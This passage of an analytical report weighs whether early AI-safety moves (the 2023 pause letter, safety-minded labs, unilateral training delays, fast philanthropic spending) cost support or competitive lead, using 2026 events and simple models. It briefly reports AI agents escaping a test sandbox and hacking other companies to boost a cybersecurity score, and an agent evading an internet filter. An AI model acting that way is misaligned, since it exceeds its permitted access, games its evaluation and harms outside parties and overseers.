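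The 2023 signatories had asked developers to stop at once, whereas the employees asked for the means to slow down later. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz stresses that they did not ask anyone to change pace immediately. They also acknowledged that no company could slow down alone. Perhaps they had learned from the earlier failure, although Fortune suggests they may have been careful because they were addressing a wary administration. Companies could accept this request. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with the White House.

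Recent events had made Altman more receptive. A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score better on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

Amodei changed his position as well. In January he had called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In September he published an essay in favour of slowing down, which Altman and Musk endorsed. At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but he proposed federal legislation with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development. California's law had lost this kind of compulsory outside scrutiny between 2024 and 2025. UA.News' *A six-week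 pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that on the day *Part 2* appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people. Brockman had given $25 million that year to the campaign against strict regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI had also begun delaying some of their training.

Public opinion moved the same way, or had never moved back. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), a conservative column that opposes a general slowdown, cites a September poll in which a majority, Trump voters included, favoured an immediate halt to developing superintelligence. In another, 63 per cent thought the technology could destroy humanity. In NBC's exit poll at the November elections, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their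 choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Voters were angry about data centres in their neighbourhoods, inequality and cyberattacks as well as extinction, so these answers do not amount to a mandate for a pause. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, but someone who wants a data centre built elsewhere may have no view on a treaty. Amodei, writing while Washington was still dismissive, described the public as very concerned about AI, sometimes for mistaken reasons such as its use of water. The 2023 alarms therefore do not seem to have exhausted the public's patience, even if they exhausted that of some politicians.

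### The resistance that remained

Trump answered the September essay by saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He blamed "very negative forces" for the opposition to AI, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. At the end of that month he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the leading companies on internal controls and outside auditors. After meeting officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of an independent board committee by the end of January 2027, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported.

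Such an accord can lead to a law or replace one. Townhall praises it because it "beats years of rulemaking" and keeps development from stalling. When Karnofsky recommended voluntary company policies in 2023, he accepted the risk that they would replace laws.

In Beijing a foreign ministry spokesman called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times described his essay as a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). China was reacting not only to his call for a slowdown but also to his claim that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and to his request that the United States keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The Global Times said the essay's true purpose was to curb Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s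 calls to slow AI* (2026). By putting both requests in one essay, Amodei made it easy for China, whose cooperation he needed, to dismiss the call for a slowdown. The damage seems to have been limited, since the two governments set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents before the end of the month.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but their 56 Senate seats are short of the 60 votes most legislation needs, and Trump can veto what passes. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that they will struggle to pass AI legislation, though some sceptical Republicans may help.

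The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, has sponsors from both parties. Its first version would have barred states from adding their own rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic sponsor proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Supporters of regulation therefore have a stronger negotiating position than in 2025, but there was still no federal law by early December 2026.

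The election also carries a danger for them. Holly Elmore feared that Trump would call for a pause and push his opponents towards acceleration. The opposite has happened. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats winning with campaigns against technology donors who had mostly funded Republicans. If controlling AI becomes a Democratic cause, the next Republican majority may undo those controls, as Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

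### How long the backlash lasted

In federal policy, the setback that followed early action on AI risk lasted a little under fifteen months, from the repeal of Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 to the alarm over Mythos in April 2026. In California, the setback lasted a year. There is little sign of one in public opinion, and only the directors of OpenAI never regained what they lost.

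The costs were mostly moderate. The federal government lost its reporting system, California lost a year and the strictest parts of its bill, and Colorado lost its safety duties before they had much chance to work. But much of the preparatory work survived. The FRONTIER Act applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 calculations, the same figure as in Biden's cancelled order and in SB 1047. People who draft AI laws in 2026 can build on earlier work, which is roughly what Grace and Dai would predict, but they may also have inherited the kind of training threshold that the *International AI Safety Report* describes as outdated.

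A backlash could still do harm. Shulman fears that a pause may be available only once, and this remains untested because no major power has tried one. As far as anyone knows, no system in 2025 could have caused a catastrophe, so the United States lost only preparation in that year's retreat. A retreat of the same length starting in 2027 could be far more serious. Support also returned after a series of frightening incidents. Without them, the people who had asked in 2023 might still have been waiting to be heard when the first dangerous system arrived.

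### No comparison case

No one can observe the same years without the 2023 letter, so the best available evidence of how much political support it used up is a set of rough comparisons.

Britain and the EU also cooled towards AI safety in 2025. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the EU began work on postponing its high-risk rules. Their politics differed from America's, and neither had a change of government like Trump's that year, so a common cause such as worry about economic growth looks more likely than overreach in America. But politicians copy one another across borders, so the American mood may have spread to Britain and the EU.

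If Trump cancelled AI rules no more readily than Biden's climate rules, campaigners for an AI pause are unlikely to be the reason. But the Republican platform did single out Biden's AI order, possibly in reaction to the alarm about AI in 2023.

The most useful comparison would be with a group that kept quiet until 2026 and then asked. The company employees come closest. Many of them had not campaigned before, and companies received their letter much better than the 2023 letter. Campaigners may use up their own goodwill without using up that of newcomers. But it may equally be that the employees asked for less, that their bosses had helped with the wording, or that OpenAI's agents had just broken into other companies. One letter is not enough evidence to tell these explanations apart.

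By the end of 2026, more people in government, industry and the electorate wanted AI controlled than in 2023, so events had more than replaced any support the early requests used up. The amount they used up would matter most in a year without alarming events.

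## Whether early moves speed up the race or give away a lead

Alarming incidents in 2026 revived public support for controlling AI with little effort from campaigners. A developer that stops work and falls behind gets no similar help from events, and has to catch up with rivals that kept working. People who act early because they fear AI can also add to the competition by founding their own companies, and a halt in training can let computing power build up, allowing a sudden jump in AI capabilities later.

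### Companies founded out of fear

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, worried that Google, which had bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014, would build AGI first and control it. Earlier in 2015 Altman had written to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. In 2021 seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. They wanted a company that put safety first from the start, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*.

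In both cases, people moved their careers and their backers' money early because they expected dangerous AI and wanted careful people to be the ones building it.

Critics say this brought the danger closer. Before he left OpenAI, Amodei pioneered GPT-3, which Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) describes as the seeds of ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 pushed Google into releasing a rival within months. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to superintelligence, Anthropic induces others to race. Amodei thinks Anthropic can raise safety standards across the industry most effectively when it is ahead, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

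Defenders reply that others would have built the technology anyway. Anthropic, quoted in Lawfare, argues that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than others. The history partly supports this. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and Google had its own chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT appeared, but had not opened it to the general public. OpenAI probably affected when the race started more than whether it would start, and the timing matters a great deal to anyone who thinks safety research needs more time.

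Anthropic's restraint at that stage is awkward for both sides. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began selling Claude the following March. As the defenders would predict, one company's caution did not prevent the race. But OpenAI, the rival that went ahead, had founders who reasoned in much the same way. The argument that others will go ahead anyway becomes truer each time someone acts on it. Two of those founders later started their own AI companies. Musk founded xAI, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 after leaving OpenAI.

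Other leading developers copied Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei also describes telling new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies usually became more interested in the practice afterward, and adds in a footnote that this still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz takes that as a reason not to race, since Anthropic could set a good example from second place.

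If founding these companies was a mistake, nobody can undo it. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees and public shareholders. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus the company filed before selling shares, its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Closing Anthropic now would send its customers to those rivals without bringing back the smaller field of 2020.

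The way things turned out may still have an advantage. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero judges that two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominate the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch up. Both companies' chief executives say that development should slow down. If Google had stayed alone in front, only one company would have had to agree to a slowdown, but nobody knows whether Google would have done so.

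### How much time a lead can buy

A company's lead limits how long it can pause development alone. Suppose a developer is three months ahead and its nearest rival keeps working at the same speed. The developer can pause for six weeks and still be six weeks ahead, but after three months the rival has caught up, and any further caution affects only the second-best systems. If both pause, the gap stays at three months, so the pause can last as long as both keep to it.

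The same arithmetic applies to countries. Amodei estimates that American AI companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese companies is usually no longer than six to twelve months (WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). In his September essay, he wrote that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment work (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

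On those figures, Anthropic could gain a few months at most by giving up its entire lead. All the American developers together could gain six to twelve months, but would then be level with China. Most of the extra time Amodei wants would have to come from China slowing down too, which is why his plan ends with international coordination. Until then, the restrictions on chip sales to China help preserve the American lead.

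Amodei used to see little value in a slowdown. In La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026), he says that models in 2023 were too limited for researchers to seriously study problems such as deception, autonomous hacking or loss of control. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into these problems. His reasoning is close to Shulman's for saving a pause until AI can automate AI research, and it implies that giving up a lead to slow down in 2023 would have achieved little.

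### Four months without Mythos

Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company over a leaked draft of an AI safety bill. Amodei listed the delay among nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially, and wrote that "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

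The delay gave defenders a head start. In April, roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, had access so that they could find and repair flaws in widely used software, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* By October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting such flaws. Nobody can save a lead indefinitely. This one had almost run out eight months after it began, and it would have done so whether or not Anthropic had used it to protect anyone.

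Amodei was defending his company when he made his estimate, and the delay may have had a less noble reason. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) suggests that a shortage of computing power probably also influenced the decision. If Anthropic did not have enough chips to offer Mythos to all its customers in April, it gave up less than he says. Both reasons could have applied, and outsiders cannot tell how much each one mattered.

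Holding back a model is also a milder step than halting development. A company that delays a release can still use the model in its own research, and its competitors can't train their systems on the model's answers, a form of copying known as distillation. Anthropic probably gave up mostly sales. Other precautions cost it sales too. Amodei says that its safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes use this to win customers.

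### Training that stopped

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past an internet filter, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, and any testing or use in which they operated tools, until it was confident that it had added safeguards. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*).

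That summer, Anthropic also suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training exercises after its models got into outside computer systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The two leading developers each stopped some of their work within a few weeks of each other, without any agreement. When rivals have the same kind of accident at about the same time, their pauses partly offset each other and neither falls far behind.

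Anthropic's next delay was more deliberate. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The delay is at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, from theft. It had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and was moving over 100 more (Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*).

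If Anthropic's lead was three months, six weeks used up almost half of it. But a thief who copied the weights could erase the lead in a day, so time spent on security may preserve more of the lead than it uses up.

The essay also contained a rule that, for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. The delays are meant to prevent a rapid loop in which each AI builds the next before anyone has examined it.

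A wait of this kind uses up much less of a lead than a halt of the same length, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make them 20 per cent faster. A 14-day wait then sets them back by a little over two days, and a 90-day wait by 15. If the new model would double their speed, a 90-day wait sets them back by 45 days. So the rule causes little delay while AI gives modest help, but much more once AI does most of the research work, the situation Amodei has in mind. A legal wait would apply to all American developers, so it would not change their order, but it would use up some of their lead over China.

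### Whether anyone can check

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Outsiders did not see the original November date and will not see when pretraining starts, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The same problem applies to the 14-day rule, because Anthropic decides what counts as safety research rather than capabilities work, and has not promised to publish a record of which projects used the new model.

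There is some outside evidence for the delay. Anthropic had listed it as a risk to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so the newsletter's author believes that something was delayed. But he notes that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, since Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement. That is weak evidence, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

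Independent evaluators with the same kind of access as employees could do some of the checking. In September, Anthropic committed to admitting them, and OpenAI followed. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Mowshowitz says evaluators are not getting the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

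If a company stops work, its rivals may feel able to stop too, provided they can verify that it has stopped. Otherwise they have to assume that it is still working, and the company gives up some of its lead without slowing anyone else down.

### Promises that didn't last

Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally lasted less than two and a half years, from its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 to the rewrite of February 2026. Anthropic had also promised in 2023 that before reaching any safety level, it would define the one above it. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level in May 2025 without having fully defined the next one. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a later revision. The company says its newer policy defines capability thresholds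 for the next level, though without the detailed warning signs it had originally promised.

A company risks little by promising to pause even if its rivals don't when its models are weak and few people expect it to stop soon. It has much more to lose once it has a strong model and close rivals, which is also when outsiders most need it to keep the promise. A regulator who relied on such a promise in 2023 would have lost more than two years that could have been spent writing a law.

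Promising to slow down only if rivals do too does not solve the problem. Anthropic offered in June 2026 to slow down if every rival did the same, and Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the pace of frontier development has to be managed across the whole industry.

Yet the company has been more cautious than its policy requires. In the same month that it withdrew its commitment to pause alone, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class model, which it then kept from the public for four months. The November delay was also unilateral. Anthropic's early promises were therefore a poor guide to what it later did, in both directions. Withdrawing the commitment left the company free to choose, but it also meant that other people could no longer hold it to that promise.

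### Computing power that piles up

Even a pause that everyone joins may create the compute overhang that worried Karnofsky. In recent years, the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown roughly fivefold a year. At that pace, it would multiply by about 2.2 (the square root of five) in half a year.

A developer whose largest training run used 100 units of compute on 1 January would normally reach about 150 by the end of March and 224 by the end of June. If it halts for those six months while chip factories keep working, it can catch up in July by going straight from 100 to 224. But nobody will have trained the 150-unit model, in which researchers might have noticed a dangerous new ability while it was still weak.

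Developers train a new largest model infrequently, so each step up in computing power is already large. A developer that normally does so once a year uses five times as much computing power for each model as for the last. After a six-month halt, its next model would use about 11 times as much, and after a six-week halt, about 6 times.

The table shows the extra jump after halts of different lengths. The last column assumes that training methods also improve, so that the same chips achieve three times as much each year. The threefold figure is only an illustration.

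| Length of halt | More computing power | More computing power and better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.06 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 weeks | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 6 months | 2.2 times | 3.9 times |
| 1 year | 5 times | 15 times |

The middle column probably overstates the risk in one respect, because developers would not leave their chips idle. Computing power was scarce in 2026. R&D World reports that OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, in March, saying that it needed the chips for other work, and that in April Anthropic stopped customers from using their subscriptions through outside tools. A developer short of computing power would use the chips freed by a halt in training to serve customers, and would lose revenue when it took them back at the end of the halt. That makes a sudden jump more expensive, but a company might still accept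 a few months of lower revenue to get ahead.

Growth could also be slower than fivefold. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* explains that there is a gap between the computing capacity companies have under contract and the capacity that has permits and power. The interviewer adds that less new capacity than expected may come online in the next year. If computing power for training grew only threefold a year, a six-month halt would allow a jump of about 1.7 times.

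Existing contracts make it less likely that a long pause would slow the growth in computing capacity in the short term, though some people expect it would because developers would stop ordering chips. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, so much of the hardware would arrive anyway.

Better methods raise the risk. *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic* argued that very capable AI could greatly speed up AI research even without much more computing power for experiments, partly through improvements made after a model's main training. Karnofsky expected such work to continue under a ban on large training runs, and it may already be accelerating. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier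 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that about 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from the company's own use of AI.

The danger depends largely on how a pause ends. If a regulator allowed each new training run to use at most 50 per cent more computing power than the largest before it, developers would need two steps to cover the 2.2-fold jump, and researchers could examine the first model before anyone trained the second. The regulator would have to measure training runs and enforce the limit, but a government that had enforced the pause would already be doing both.

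None of the 2026 delays tested this. Anthropic's six-week delay would allow a jump of about 1.2 times, less than the normal difference between successive models.

### How quickly the losses came back

Some people at Anthropic have feared that falling behind would be nearly impossible to recover from. *The Checklist*, an Anthropic researcher's plan for succeeding at safety, warns that the company will have lost most of its opportunity to contribute if it cannot find enough computing power, botches a major training run or misses an important new technique.

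In 2026 Anthropic regained its lead much faster than that. In June, when it released Mythos to the public, it still had "pole position" according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), though Axios thought the lead could be fleeting. Over the next three months Anthropic struggled against OpenAI. Its revenue still grew by 45 per cent, but Mowshowitz considered that disappointing by Anthropic's standards. He blames a temporary drop in the quality of its models, customers' objections to how long it kept their data, and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. After Opus 5.5 appeared on 22 September, he thought Anthropic clearly had the best product again. It had lost and regained its lead in less than four months, and holding back Mythos was at most one of several causes of the loss.

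OpenAI's position is less clear. At the end of October, a month after the company stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz was still waiting for its next models before saying whether it had caught up.

Anthropic had the money to recover quickly, with about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A smaller developer that gave up six weeks might not have had the money to catch up. Even Anthropic can't recover everything it gave up, because Chinese developers now have a model that nearly matches Mythos at hacking, and they will keep it however well Anthropic does later. But the repairs that Anthropic's partners made during the delay are also permanent.

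The 2026 experience becomes a less useful guide as AI research speeds up. If METR's estimate is right, six weeks of Anthropic's work on such tasks now achieves about as much as twelve weeks did a year earlier. A company that falls six weeks behind would then be further behind in ability than it would have been in 2025. If its rivals' better models are also doing more of the research, the gap may widen before the company can close it.

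## Whether early spending leaves funders with nothing for later

Anthropic can pay to catch up after a delay, but most people who work on AI risk outside the large companies depend on grants, and their funders can spend their money only once. A foundation that expects AGI in 2028 and spends nearly everything by then may have little left if AGI arrives in 2036.

Spending too early is merely wasteful if lasting results from the early grants, or money from new donors, can still get the later work done in time. For funding, q in the earlier model is the chance that neither can.

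### What to buy first

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), set out the main reasons for working earlier or later. He calls the reason to wait nearsightedness: the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see which work will help. Someone might spend ten years on one approach to AI safety, then learn that the danger lay elsewhere or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

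Other work is more valuable when done early. Recruits bring in more recruits, training benefits people for their whole careers, and a movement heading in the wrong direction benefits from finding out soon. Ord thought such work could be worth ten times as much as usual. Some research also has stages that can't be done in parallel. But Ord warned that a movement that grows too fast may become more likely to collapse.

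Funders who save their money don't need to foresee what will be useful, because they can decide later what to buy. Spending it gives up some of that flexibility, even when the purchase is a good one. Ord advised building up people, influence and funds first and paying for most of the specialised research in later decades. He relied on a survey in which AI experts gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. If such AI arrives in the early 2030s, it is already time to fund that research.

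A year later Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to do more of it early. Many people will be able to work on a danger that comes in fifty years, but only those working now can prepare for one that comes soon. He compared an extra unit of work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years (S) with one aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away (L):

value of S ÷ value of L = (p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S)

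Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is the total work people will have done on the problem by the time they need a solution. The last term is inverted because each extra unit of work matters less when a lot has already been done. The median guesses of his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for the three terms were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these guesses, preparing for early AI was about three times as valuable as preparing for later AI, although they thought early AI was much less likely.

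Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work done now attracts more work later, and it reverses the answer, making preparation for later AI about one and a half times as valuable as preparation for AI that comes soon. The inputs are also uncertain. Only five people estimated the last term, and their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30, enough to move the first model's result from about 0.5 to about 10. Cotton-Barratt concluded mainly that neither kind of work is worth vastly more than the other. He also worried that a large effort based on AI coming soon would look silly if it didn't, and would make it harder to get attention later.

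### How fast to spend

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer (2022) tried to calculate a spending rate. They imagine one funder who controls all the money for AI in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest.

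Research and influence both have diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research budget produces only about 23 per cent more research. Research also loses about 3 per cent of its value a year, while influence loses half in under three years. Influence fades because the developers the funder knows may fall behind others, and it becomes more expensive as more people compete for it.

In the model, research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. Each year's chance is weighted by the probability that AGI arrives that year, and the best spending schedule is the one with the highest total.

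Their main estimates start with a $4 billion fund that grows 20 per cent a year at first and 8.5 per cent eventually. They assume a 10 per cent chance of success if AGI arrived immediately. The table shows roughly what share of the fund should be spent each year from 2022 to 2030, according to the model.

| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
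| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Actual spending was at most 3 per cent. The best schedule raised the model's measure of success by 39 per cent compared with a steady 4 per cent if AGI was likely around 2030 and safety was of medium difficulty, but by only 12 per cent if AGI was likely around 2050. In November 2022 an extension that allowed for uncertainty about nearly every input put the best spending rate lower, at about 8 per cent a year until 2030 and 6 per cent after that.

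These figures are rough. Cook estimated the model's inputs, of which there are about 40, and said he had spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". In another simple model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the recommended spending rate is only 5 per cent a year even when AGI is about a decade away. Shorter timelines mean faster spending in both models, but the recommended amounts differ.

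Spending early need not empty the fund. A fund that grows by 20 per cent and spends 12 per cent ends the year larger than it began. In Cook and Corlouer's table, only the spending rates for AGI around 2030 would shrink such a fund during the years of fast growth.

### A fund of 100 units

In an example made up for this report, a funder starts with 100 units, earns no interest and spends the whole fund. Its progress each year equals the square root of what it spends that year, so spending four times as much achieves twice as much.

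The fast plan spends 50 a year for two years and achieves 2 × √50, or 14.1, whenever AI arrives. The slow plan spends 10 a year. If AI arrives after three years, it has achieved 3 × √10, or 9.5, and if AI arrives after ten, 31.6. So the fast plan loses 55 per cent of the achievable value in the long case, and the slow plan achieves 33 per cent less than the fast one in the short case. (A funder who knew that AI was three years away would spend a third of the fund each year and achieve 17.3.)

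Spending too early is the larger mistake here, contrary to the asymmetry premise. The fast plan makes more progress on average only if the chance of the short case is above 79 per cent. A middle plan of spending 20 a year for five years does fairly well in both cases, with progress of 13.4 and 22.4.

But safety depends on whether there is enough progress to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose that takes 12 units. The fast plan then succeeds in both cases, and the slow plan fails in the short one. If it takes 20 units, the fast plan fails in both cases and the slow plan succeeds in the long one. This is why the S-shaped curve matters so much to Cook and Corlouer, and why a funder's view of how hard the problem is can matter as much as its forecast.

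The example also assumes that no one else gives money. Suppose a new donor adds 100 units after two years, and the funders then spread all their money evenly over the next eight years.

| | AI after 3 years | AI after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fast plan, no new donor | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Slow plan, no new donor | 9.5 | 31.6 |
| Fast plan, new donor | 17.7 | 42.4 |
| Slow plan, new donor | 11.1 | 44.3 |

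The fast plan now loses only 4 per cent in the long case, while the slow plan is 37 per cent worse in the short case. The chance of early AI needed to justify the fast plan falls from 79 per cent to 22 per cent, or to 63 per cent if the new donor has only an even chance of appearing. A funder deciding how quickly to spend is therefore betting on future donations from others as well as on the date of AGI. Cook and Corlouer admit that their model handles new donors poorly, because its fund grows only in proportion to its current size.

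### The donor who disappeared

The model's main estimates were out of date within weeks. When Cook and Corlouer published it in October 2022, they put the wealth behind effective altruism at $32.3 billion, including $17 billion held by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His philanthropic Future Fund had launched that February and said it hoped to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. The Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

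The fortune behind the Fund vanished because FTX had taken its customers' deposits, not because the Fund spent too fast, though people sometimes treat its collapse as a warning against fast spending. Cook and Corlouer estimated that it had given about $31 million to work on AI risk, at most 1.9 per cent a year of the money they assumed was set aside for that purpose. The Fund would have had nothing left even if it had given half as much, and if it had given twice as much, more of its grantees would have faced demands to return the money. Effective Ventures, a group of charities close to the movement, agreed to repay about $27 million.

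The pace of spending also did harm. People left their jobs to start AI safety organisations because money suddenly seemed plentiful, and a few months later many more of them were competing for roughly the old amount. Ord had warned about this kind of growth. A slower start would have put fewer people in that position, but it would not have saved the Fund.

The collapse also changes the calculation for other funders. Cook and Corlouer based their 20 per cent growth rate on the rise in the movement's wealth since 2015. Without Bankman-Fried's fortune, the same calculation gives about 7 per cent. In their model, slower growth means slower spending, though still faster than funders were spending at the time. The collapse shows that keeping money is risky too, because it can disappear before its owner spends it.

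Total funding for work on AI risk recovered fairly quickly. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). That is more than five times what the Future Fund had given to work on AI risk. But a project that closed in early 2023 missed the year when governments first took a serious interest in AI risk.

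### The money in 2026

Coefficient Giving's commitments rose to $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, and in September it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. If the fund were still the $4 billion that Cook and Corlouer assumed, $1 billion would be 25 per cent of it, a share that would be optimal in their model only if AGI were near. The comparison is rough because the fund has certainly changed and some of the grants cover two or three years.

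Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main funders, whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, compared with roughly $570 million in 2025. Many of the figures are guesses and a few grants appear twice, but total giving has probably about tripled.

Coefficient Giving wants to spend quickly because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and because it expects new donors and wants organisations to be large enough to use those donors' money well. It argues that money today is worth more than money in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. Funders also learn what works by spending, as a contributor to *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* points out, and other funders can learn from the results.

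But Coefficient Giving also says that its main constraint is staff time, not money. When a funder can't find or check enough good projects, extra spending achieves less, which strengthens the case for saving some of the money.

*We need unhobbled donors* (2026), a post by someone who works on AI safety policy and communications, applies the asymmetry premise to donors, arguing that giving too early does little harm compared with giving late. It lists things that are hard to get with late money: the trust of policymakers, which takes years to earn; experienced staff; and influence over an election, which is impossible once the election is over. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, makes a similar case for defending Britain's AI safety institutions while that is still cheaper than rebuilding them. These are good reasons to pay for some things early, but they justify spending nearly everything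 early only if more money is coming.

### Whether the new donors will arrive in time

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and the company plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that wealth from the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. If a twentieth of that went to AI safety, it would equal everything on Manifund's list for 2026.

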